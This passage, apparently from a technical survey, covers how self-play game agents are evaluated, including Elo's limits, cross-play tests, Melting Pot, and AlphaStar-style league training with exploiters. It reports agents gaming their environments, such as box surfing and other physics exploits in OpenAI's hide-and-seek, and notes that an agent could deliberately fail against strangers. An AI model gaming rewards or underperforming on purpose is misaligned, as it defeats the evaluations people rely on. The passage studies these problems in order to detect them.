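Despite these objections, Elo can predict real matches well. It assumes that each player has a fixed strength and that differences in strength determine the odds. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports that statistical tests rejected this model on all eight datasets examined. Yet Elo or one of its close relatives, Glicko and TrueSkill, predicted results better than more flexible methods in Renju (a form of five-in-a-row), chess, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and Go.

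The table shows four of the datasets. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and always guessing 50% would score 0.693. The pairwise method uses each pair's past win rate.

| Dataset | Matches per player | Elo | mElo | Pairwise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

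Tang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data. The tennis dataset has only 190,230 matches among 7,245 players, who could form about 26 million pairs. Most pairs have never met, so a method that tries to learn each matchup has very little to learn from. Elo learns only one number per player, and does so quickly. In simulations with more matches per player, the flexible methods caught up with Elo and could overtake it.

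This defense applies less to self-play populations, because a researcher filling in a payoff table typically has tens or hundreds of agents and can simulate as many matches as the budget allows. Lin and Wu (2025) used data of this kind in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*: 91 decks from the card game Hearthstone, with about 10 million matches, and 45 civilizations from the strategy game Age of Empires II, with 1.3 million. Their method, Elo-RCC, adds a learned category to each rating, along with a table of which categories counter which. On held-out matches, it identified the stronger side in 94% of Hearthstone pairings and 75% of Age of Empires pairings, compared with 81% and 65% for Elo with small updates that suited the data. mElo did worse than Elo on both games, at 61% and 51%, so a method that can represent cycles doesn't necessarily learn them.

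Elo rankings also depend on how opponents are chosen. Tang and colleagues prove that Elo eventually ranks players correctly if opponents are drawn uniformly at random and better players do at least as well as worse ones against every opponent. If opponents are chosen another way, the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data. Training runs rarely choose opponents uniformly, so ratings from a separate round-robin tournament are safer than ratings collected during training.

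### What ratings reveal about degenerate play

An analyst can learn more from two ratings of the same table than from either one alone. If an agent has a high plain average but the same Nash average as everyone else, like paper in the population with two rocks, its lead probably comes from copies or weak opponents. This is a warning sign that its strategy only counters its current opponents. A large cyclic part in the table is another reason to distrust a rising Elo score.

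None of these methods can identify a rule exploit, because they use only match results. X ranks first under all of them. Its Elo rating would keep rising as long as it kept winning, and methods that remove the effects of cycles and copies leave its lead intact.

Ratings can't reveal a missing opponent either, so every agent in an all-rock population gets the same rating. Adding a single paper player from another run lowers every rock's Nash average to −1, while the paper player's is 0. With a plain average, one paper among a hundred rocks would lower each rock's score by only about 0.01. Ratings that ignore copies therefore work well for tests with outsiders, since one opponent with a real counter-strategy can change the result no matter how many similar agents the population contains.

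## Exploits of the rules and tests with outsiders

Ways to catch a rule exploit include changing the game, testing the agent on another task, and watching it play. A 2019 experiment at the AI company OpenAI, in which agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, illustrates why these methods are useful.

### Box surfing

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them so that the other team couldn't move them, but they got no reward for using the objects. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers were frozen for the first 96. After that, the hiders scored +1 per step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse.

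At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. About 10 million games later, the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the arena.

After 380 million games, the seekers started dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The researchers, who had thought the previous stage was the last, called this box surfing. After 458 million games, the hiders learned to counter it by locking all the boxes before building, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

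Box surfing is possible because agents move by applying a force to themselves, which works even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent stands on a box while holding it, the box moves too.

The reward curve was a poor guide to these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the defense, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Box surfing raised box movement only slightly, and someone had to watch the games to learn that agents were riding the boxes.

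Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list describes other flaws the agents exploited. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Baker told Quanta that box surfing was exciting to see. The paper counts it as one of six stages of emerging strategy, but also lists it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. A researcher who wanted skills that transfer to real boxes would consider it a rule exploit.

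### Why strong opponents don't expose the flaw

The ratings in the previous section, exploitability and the measured gain in PSRO are all calculated for the game as programmed, so X, the strategy that crashes its opponent's program, does well on all of them.

Box surfing was less powerful than X because the hiders found a defense, but that defense doesn't expose the flaw either. Once the hiders lock every box, the two sides could be close to an equilibrium in which the hiders spend their preparation time countering a threat that exists only because of a programming decision.

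Held-out opponents have the same limitation, since X can crash their programs too. Hiders from another training run would probably lose to box surfing if that run had stopped at ramp defense, and do better if it had reached the final stage, so the result would mostly reflect how long that run had lasted. Human opponents, such as the professionals who played StarCraft against AI agents, can at least report that a win looked strange.

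### Repairing the flaw and replaying

The most direct check is to fix the suspected flaw and have the same agents play again without further training. Suppose a new referee program prevents crashes, and X throws rock whenever its attempt to crash the opponent fails.

| X's result | Original game | Repaired game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Against rock | +1 | 0 |
| Against paper | +1 | −1 |
| Against scissors | +1 | +1 |
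| Exploitability | 0 | 1 |

X now plays the same as any other rock player. The equivalent repair for box surfing would be to ignore an agent's movement force unless the agent is touching the ground.

A repair can also hurt agents that never used the flaw, because they learned under the old physics. Replaying agents saved before the exploit appeared helps estimate this effect. If surfing seekers fell from 60% of games won to 35%, and earlier seekers fell from 40% to 37%, the exploit would account for roughly 22 points of the surfing seekers' 25-point drop.

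Changing the reward sometimes fixes an exploit. In hide-and-seek, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it indefinitely when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The final version deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-meter square.

### Varying the game

Researchers who don't suspect a particular exploit, and so have nothing to repair, can vary the game and see which strategies still work. Baker and colleagues tested trained agents with four to six hiders instead of at most three, and with three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, which suggests that their play wasn't tied to the exact numbers in training.

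Box surfing would probably pass this test, though, because adding ramps and boxes doesn't change the movement rule. A variation can expose an exploit only if it affects something the exploit relies on.

In another of the team's games, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in. The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders who went near the walls. The trap emerged twice as fast without the penalty and half as fast when the penalty applied for the whole game, but the hiders built it every time. Since the trap depends on pushing frozen seekers, fixing them to the floor would have been a more informative change.

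### Testing skills separately

Baker and colleagues also tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything useful outside the game. They designed five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects and trained the hide-and-seek agents on each. For comparison, they also trained agents from scratch and agents that had first learned to explore through rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

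| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the explorers |
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slower |

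(In the counting task, the researchers froze the agents and trained only a small program to read the answer from their memory.)

The shelter result is surprising because these agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI's post concludes that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but couldn't use the skill elsewhere after a small amount of training. A failed transfer test is therefore weak evidence of an exploit, since the agent may have a real skill that it can use only in the game where it learned it.

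Comparing agents from different stages of training is more informative. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. On the two building tasks, first-stage agents did about as well as later ones, even though they had not yet learned to use tools. Counting was best in the first stage and then got worse. So the later strategies improved navigation and memory, but did not measurably improve how agents handled objects. Most of these results come from only three training runs, and the differences were small. External benchmarks are used in a similar way for language models trained by self-play.

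### Joint policy correlation

Outsiders are much better at revealing strategies that depend on a particular training partner. Lanctot and colleagues measured this dependence in the paper that introduced PSRO. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, then had player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every run. They call the resulting table a joint policy correlation matrix. Here is an invented example with three runs, where each entry is the two players' combined score.

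| | Player 2, run A | Player 2, run B | Player 2, run C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Player 1, run A** | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| **Player 1, run B** | 15 | 28 | 12 |
| **Player 1, run C** | 24 | 18 | 32 |

Agents that trained together are on the diagonal, with an average score D of 30. The other six entries have an average O of 18. The proportional loss is

(D − O) / D = (30 − 18) / 30 = 40%

Lanctot and colleagues calculated this loss for agents that learned independently in three kinds of game. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam and loses none when hit. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfind both must reach their destinations. The last column is for a parallel approximation of PSRO.

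| Game and map | Same run | Different runs | Loss | Loss with PSRO variant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

The loss was larger on the bigger laser-tag maps, where agents see less of what is going on. It was close to zero in the other two games, presumably because they require little coordination.

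The percentage can mislead without the scores behind it. Agents that score 2 with every partner have no loss, but they are worse than the agents in the invented example. The PSRO variant also had good scores. On the small4 map, it scored 15.90 across runs, almost three times as much as the independent learners, and only slightly less than they did within runs.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Such cross-play matters most in cooperative games, where two agents can develop a private code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

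Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1 and get that score in training. The choice among the nine is arbitrary, so agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine and average 0.11 together. They would do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a different reward and so the only one they could both single out.

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, finds the 0.9 lever by randomly relabeling the interchangeable parts of the game. An agent that chooses one of the nine equal levers matches its relabeled partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever keeps its label, so an agent that chooses it always matches its partner.

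The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints to build five stacks of cards, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that self-play agents might agree that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". This works well until one of them plays with a partner who takes the hint literally.

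Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play raised scores between independently trained agents, but the agents still did worse with partners they hadn't trained with. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with Other-Play agents from other training runs (28% lower), and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human play (49% lower).

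### Held-out populations in Melting Pot

Cross-play takes its outsiders from other runs of the same method. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard set of outsiders instead. Developers can train agents in a game for as long as they like, then test them in the same game with a "background population" the agents have never encountered, much as image classifiers are tested on images held out of training. The first version had over 80 test scenarios, with two to sixteen players.

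In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and play with a few strangers. In others, they are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' habits. A third type fills every seat with copies of one agent, which would expose a freeloader in Clean Up, a game in which berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. An agent that only picks berries could do well among agents that clean, but a group of its copies would soon run out of berries.

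The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show up in training scores. For example, agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained to maximize their own reward.

Melting Pot keeps the rules and physics the same in training and test scenarios to isolate how well agents handle unfamiliar individuals. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) follows the same protocol. A physics bug that an agent exploits in training would therefore still be present in every test scenario.

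### When separate runs learn the same habits

All of these tests assume that the outsiders really differ from the agents being tested. Most cross-play studies change only the random seed, but a stranger's agent would come from different code. To check whether this matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, made 22 implementations of Other-Play that differed in details such as network design and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. Eleven implementations played well enough to keep.

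Agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, while agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual shortcut of testing agents with partners from other seeds instead of other implementations, at least for one method in one cooperative game. But one team wrote all the variants, and independent teams might make more varied choices.

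A more serious problem is that separate runs may share a habit, which cross-play would miss. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) looked for shared habits in populations of four self-play policies, each from a different seed. In their simplest game, two agents score by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. Across five populations, the four policies used an average of only 2.8 landmarks, and in one population all four chose the west landmark.

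Teiletche and colleagues describe this as a collapse to a few conventions. But four policies that each picked a landmark at random would cover about 2.7 on average, so the figure shows only that a few seeds can easily miss some of the possibilities, not that training favors particular landmarks.

Their results from Overcooked are stronger evidence. In this game, two chefs put onions in a pot, cook soup, plate it and serve it. All 20 self-play policies spent most of their actions fetching onions and loading the pot, and serving rounded to 0% of actions for every policy. The game also rewarded the individual steps, so these pairs may have been collecting points for cooking soup without serving it. Pairing the policies with one another wouldn't reveal this, since they all behave this way.

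Partners with different habits did reveal it. Teiletche and colleagues trained a new agent with each population, then paired it with four scripted partners that each did only part of the job. They compared several ways of building the population, including CoMeDi and PopGen. CoMeDi, a 2023 method, rewards each new policy for being incompatible with the existing ones. In PopGen, a language model writes descriptions of different ways to play and turns them into programs. The table gives average scores over five runs.

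| Partner in Overcooked | Trained with self-play policies | Trained with CoMeDi | Trained with PopGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only loads the pot | 12 | 11 | 36 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 0 | 141 | 53 |
| Loads and starts the pot | 242 | 81 | 341 |
| Waits for the soup and serves | 0 | 112 | 53 |

The agents trained with self-play policies averaged 134 with their training partners and 63 with the scripted ones. The 63 overstates how well they did with most scripted partners, because nearly all of it comes from one. Agents trained with PopGen also dropped sharply with unfamiliar partners, from 212 to 121, but they had the best average with held-out partners in all four games tested.

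Results varied widely between runs, and none of the partners was human. PopGen may also have had an advantage because its training partners, like the test partners, were programs with distinct roles, although the researchers did withhold the test partners' behaviors from the language model.

### Different or worse?

Two skilled agents can get a low cross-play score because they follow different conventions, like drivers who keep left and drivers who keep right. In the lever game, every self-play agent earns the maximum score with its own partner. A private convention is a good solution if the designers want a team that always plays together, but it fails if they want an agent that can work with strangers.

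One way to tell whether an agent is incompetent or just follows a different convention is to relabel its actions. If one agent always chooses lever 3 and another always chooses lever 7, swapping those labels for one of them raises their score from 0 to 1, because they disagreed only about the label. If no relabeling helps, the problem is probably more than a mismatch in labels.

CoMeDi's training procedure suggests another test. Teiletche and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for being incompatible could recognize strangers and fail on purpose. To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some games with a stranger, replaces the stranger with a copy of the agent at a random moment, and rewards the agent only for what happens afterwards. An agent with a sound but different convention should recover once it has a familiar partner. One that has sabotaged the game, or can't cope with the position,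 will keep scoring badly.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a difference in conventions doesn't excuse an agent's losses to outsiders. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. In a symmetric game, two perfect agents from separate runs would therefore draw on average, however differently they play, and an agent that reliably loses to an outsider has a weakness.

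The test should also use each agent's worst result rather than the average across runs, because wins and losses in a symmetric zero-sum payoff matrix cancel out. If three runs of rock-paper-scissors end in rock, rock and paper, the average is 0, but each rock player has a −1 in its row. If all three end in rock, every result is 0, and the test needs a more varied outsider or an adversary trained for the purpose.

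With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the payoffs add up to zero. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack either player 0 or one another. If 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out, so player 0 can safely relax. Neither attacker gains by being the only one to switch to player 0, because the other's attack would then succeed. Self-play could therefore settle on this Nash equilibrium. But if player 0 keeps relaxing against two newcomers who both attack it, it loses twice the value of an attack.

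## League training in StarCraft II, 2019

League training is a way to find an agent's weaknesses during training. Alongside the agent it is meant to produce, it trains exploiters, which learn only to beat that agent or the population as a whole. DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, the first program to reach the top league of human players in StarCraft II.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time on a map they can see only part of. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions in a game of about ten minutes.

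### Why self-play wasn't enough

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post announcing the results, describes forgetting as the main drawback of self-play. StarCraft's units counter one another much like rock, paper and scissors, which makes cycles likely. Some strategies are also easier to improve than others. An agent that neglects a difficult strategy gets worse at playing it, so the strategy looks even less worth practicing.

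Fictitious self-play, which gives all earlier versions of the agent equal weight, didn't produce strong agents either. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), one problem is that the agent wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time.

New strategies are also hard to discover. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft because it hasn't learned to use them, and it is very unlikely to learn through random exploration. AlphaStar's agents therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and training penalized them for departing too far from human play.

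### Three kinds of agent

The league contains 12 learning agents and a growing collection of frozen copies of them, called players. The collection resembles a hall of fame, except that exploiters also contribute copies.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3, one per race | 3 | 6 |
| **Opponents** | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and past main agents they can no longer beat (15%) | Current main agents | All past players |
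| **When a copy joins the league** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| **Reset** | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after every copy |

A reset returned the exploiter to the agent that had only been trained to imitate humans. At AlphaStar's training speed, each main exploiter had about 22 hours, or 4 billion steps, to find a weakness before a reset. If it was winning less than 20% of its games, it could practice against earlier versions of the main agents that were closer to its own level.

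A frozen copy of an exploiter joins the league even if its strategy works only against the main agents, which then have to learn to defend against it. The training run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, the league uses prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is agent A's win rate against past player B, the probability of choosing B is

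P(B) = f(x) / sum of f over all candidate players

with one of two weightings:

- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p favors the opponents that A loses to most. A larger p concentrates more of the games on them.
- f_var(x) = x(1 − x) favors opponents close to A's own level.

Main agents normally use f_hard. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f_var, because an agent that loses every game learns little. Suppose an agent has three past players to choose from:

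| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal chances | f_hard, p = 1 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 33% | 3% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 34% | 24% | 65% |
| 10% | 33% | 62% | 76% | 23% |

The weighting matters most when a single exploiter joins a large league. If an agent beats 99 players 95% of the time but the hundredth only 5% of the time, its average win rate is still 94%. If opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would play the hundredth in 1% of its games and could ignore the weakness with little effect on its average win rate. With f_hard, that share rises to 16% for p = 1 and 78% for p = 2.

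### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a simpler setting, with one map, only Protoss players and 10 billion training steps. They measured the main agents' Elo against a fixed set of test agents. They also measured each league's relative population performance, which compares whole populations.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
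|---|---:|---:|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Exploiters therefore made the main agents stronger and the population harder to exploit. A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. Its last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

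| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | about 70% |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1540 | about 70% |

Self-play and the half-and-half mixture differ by only 21 Elo points, so ratings alone give little reason to prefer the mixture. But the agent trained by pure self-play typically lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself.

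### Blind matches against people

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. The final agents played 30 games with each race and earned ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. The agent trained only to imitate humans averaged 3,699, above 84% of ranked players.

Anonymity made the ratings more representative, since opponents played as they would against anyone else. It also kept them from studying the agent and preparing a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, quoted in DeepMind's post, could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

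### Reading the exploiters

A league also measures its own agents' weaknesses. If a main exploiter wins 70% of its games against a frozen main agent of the same race, with wins worth +1 and losses −1, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The main agent's exploitability is therefore at least 0.4.

An exploiter's training time helps show how hard the weakness is to find. Main exploiters always restart from the same imitation agent, so their times are roughly comparable. If one exploiter reaches a 70% win rate after half a billion steps and a later one needs 3 billion, the easy weaknesses are probably gone. The main agents keep learning during the attempt, however, so freezing the target would give a cleaner measurement.

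A league exploiter has to beat every player, so it looks for a weakness that the whole population shares. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference, where X is again the strategy that crashes the opponent's program.

| Players in the league | Main agent | Main exploiter can win with | League exploiter can beat everyone with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | Paper |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Rock | Paper | Nothing |
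| Rock, paper, scissors | Even mixture | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same, once training can find X | Even mixture | X | X |
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | X | Nothing | Nothing |

In the second row, only the main agent has the weakness, since the league already contains paper. In the fourth row, no player can counter X. A league exploiter that suddenly beats everyone may have found a rule exploit, so someone should watch its games before the main agent adopts the same strategy, after which neither kind of exploiter can win.

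In AlphaStar's run, the main exploiters did worse over time while the main agents did better against 17 held-out agents, each trained to follow a particular human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues interpreted both trends as signs of growing robustness. An equilibrium calculated over all the players also gave little weight to old ones, which suggests that the main agents weren't cycling.

### When exploiters are too weak

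An exploiter can also fail because it is a poor player. Suppose a well-executed surprise attack would beat the main agent 80% of the time, but an exploiter with a day of training executes it clumsily and wins 15% of its games. The low win rate is a false negative, and such errors become more likely as a run goes on, because the main agent keeps its skills while the exploiter starts again.

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. Their system generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate, and they trained only Zerg agents on one map. Training each exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened during training.

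In several repetitions, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling rush or the Roach push. Anyone who looked only at the exploiters' results could have mistaken this narrow agent for a robust one. Han and colleagues' imitation agent was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so their exploiters were further behind after each reset.

They responded with new kinds of exploiter. Some started from one of six versions of the imitation agent, each trained further on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from the earlier exploiter with the highest win rate against the main agent in the range of 20% to 50%. In a week-long comparison, these exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the small copy of AlphaStar's league, and the main agents trained against them were harder to exploit.

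The full system, with two further improvements to agent training, ran for 57 days. Its main agents then won 35 of 36 games against four players ranked Master or Grandmaster, the top two leagues. But letting exploiters inherit earlier training makes their training times less informative, because an exploiter that wins quickly may have found an easy weakness or may have started with most of the counter-strategy already learned.

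The same problem may have affected AlphaStar. Han and colleagues point out that its main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents as training went on. The exploiters' declining results may therefore reflect their own weakness rather than the main agents' robustness, and the improvement against held-out agents is better evidence of robustness.

### The cannon rush

In a cannon rush, a Protoss player secretly builds defensive cannons in or beside the opponent's base within the first few minutes. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that replays of the Battle.net games show Grandmaster players easily beating AlphaStar with this and other uncommon strategies. AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout what its opponent was doing, so it could miss the attack until it was too late.

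DeepMind's researchers knew about the cannon rush, since one of their 17 held-out agents played it. But they had trained that agent without exploiters, and it presumably executed the rush less well than a Grandmaster would. Testing an agent against a strategy shows little about its defense unless the test opponent plays the strategy well.

### Exploiters with assigned strategies

Huang and colleagues also found that exploiters lost their effectiveness late in training when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league. Their replacement, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters a build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. This narrows the search in one of two ways:

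- **Exploitative exploiters** copy the current main agent and practice one of the build orders with which it wins most often. They look for weaknesses in the detailed control of units.
- **Explorative exploiters** start from the imitation agent and practice a build order that the main agent executes poorly. They earn a reward for each correct step up to the first mistake, and look for neglected strategies.

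ROA-Star also trains its agents to scout. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and agents earn a reward when new observations improve the prediction. Adding prediction and scouting to the AlphaStar copy raised its win rate from 22% to 52% against one opponent that specialized in Stalkers, a Protoss ground unit.

After five days of training, Huang and colleagues compared each main agent's lowest win rate against the others. That rate was 6% for the AlphaStar copy, 21% with the new exploiters, 19% with prediction and scouting, and 50% with both. After ten days, they tested the two main agents against every player from both leagues.

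| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The AlphaStar copy won 70% of its games on average, yet it almost always lost to at least one player. Both systems had the same computing resources, but far fewer than the original AlphaStar, so the comparison doesn't show how the original would have done.

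Huang and colleagues then tested repeated play, which the Battle.net matches had lacked. Three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star, with time to watch replays and change strategy. ROA-Star beat one of them 12–8 and tied the other two 10–10. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that none of the players found a reliable way to beat it. But its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It had won a best-of-five against each player at the start, so it must have lost most of its later games against the two it tied. Twenty games may have been too few to show where the decline would stop.

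### A cheaper exploiter

An exploiter usually gets a reward only at the end of a game, so it takes a long time to learn which moves helped. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the main agent's own evaluation as an additional signal. After each move, the exploiter's reward is

game reward − α × γ × (main agent's estimate of its own prospects)

where α controls the strength of the signal and γ slightly discounts the future. The exploiter therefore does better by reaching positions that the main agent considers bad for itself. Bairamian and colleagues also shift the extra reward so that it is never positive, since otherwise an exploiter might prolong the game to collect more of it.

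The method was tested in duels from the fighting game For Honor, where an exploiter counted as successful if it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. Over 24 hours, the league with the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. Leagues that rewarded exploiters for landing hits or penalized them for being hit produced nine in their best runs, and ordinary exploiters did worse. A test of over 100 hours produced 16 with the new method and 13 with ordinary exploiters. The best main agent trained against the new exploiters won 66% to 80% of its duels against main agents from the other leagues.

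The method can miss weaknesses because the main agent may misjudge the positions it handles badly. If it evaluates its position as winning during a cannon rush, that evaluation will steer the exploiter away from the strategy. In Connect 4, an exploiter that relied entirely on an imperfect opponent's evaluation failed to learn. Bairamian and colleagues therefore kept α low, at 0.01 in For Honor, so that the actual result still had the most weight.

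### League-style training in 2026

Some recent systems use parts of league training but omit the exploiters. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) applies prioritized sampling to a pool of saved agents and reserves six scripted opponents for testing.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes league training for racing drones, which train against their own past versions and a fixed pool of agents trained by other methods. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the league-trained drones completed more of the race on average than agents trained by any other method, including fictitious self-play. Drones that had only trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, they completed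 only about 60% of the race. Training against varied opponents helped prevent this dependence on familiar partners. In real races, the league-trained drones finished ahead of a five-time Swiss national champion nearly every time.

Prioritized sampling alone may not make agents less exploitable, though. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared four training methods on a simple fighting game. On average, agents trained with prioritized sampling beat those from every other method. But when McDonald and colleagues trained new opponents to exploit each agent, the prioritized agents were not significantly less exploitable than agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The comparison used only five training runs per method and little tuning. The new opponents could also have missed weaknesses, because one of the game's special attacks requires a sequence that random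 play produces only about 0.001% of the time.

Adding exploiters to a league increases the amount of training it needs. In a Street Fighter experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning*, the league trained for about 700 million steps, compared with 250 million for PSRO, because it had more agents to train. Its main exploiter beat all the earlier main agents with high probability, while the current main agent outperformed almost all of its opponents.

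A strong agent may not need a league. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a simpler real-time strategy game using only its current version as the opponent. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They deployed a version that averaged the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training updates, which was stronger than the latest unaveraged version. They suggest that averaging helps the agent retain its ability to handle opponents it no longer meets.

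The 256 games against one expert are a better test of repeated play than AlphaStar's blind matches, and they suggest that any remaining weakness is hard for a person to find. A trained exploiter might still find a weakness, because it can play millions of games against a frozen copy.

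## Measuring the diversity of a population, from 2019

A league can save hundreds of agents that play almost alike, and training against all of them is then little better than training against one. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to measure diversity, both to detect this problem and to reward new agents for being different. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out that the field has no consistent definition of diversity, and two of the main measures change in opposite directions when X, the strategy that crashes its opponent's program, is added to rock, paper and scissors.

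### Acting differently and beating different opponents

Agents have behavioral diversity if they act differently, and payoff diversity if they do well against different opponents.

Suppose two agents always throw rock, but one of them taps the table first. The tap doesn't affect the result, so the agents have identical rows in the payoff matrix even though they behave differently. A more realistic case is two chess programs that prefer different openings but have the same results against every opponent.

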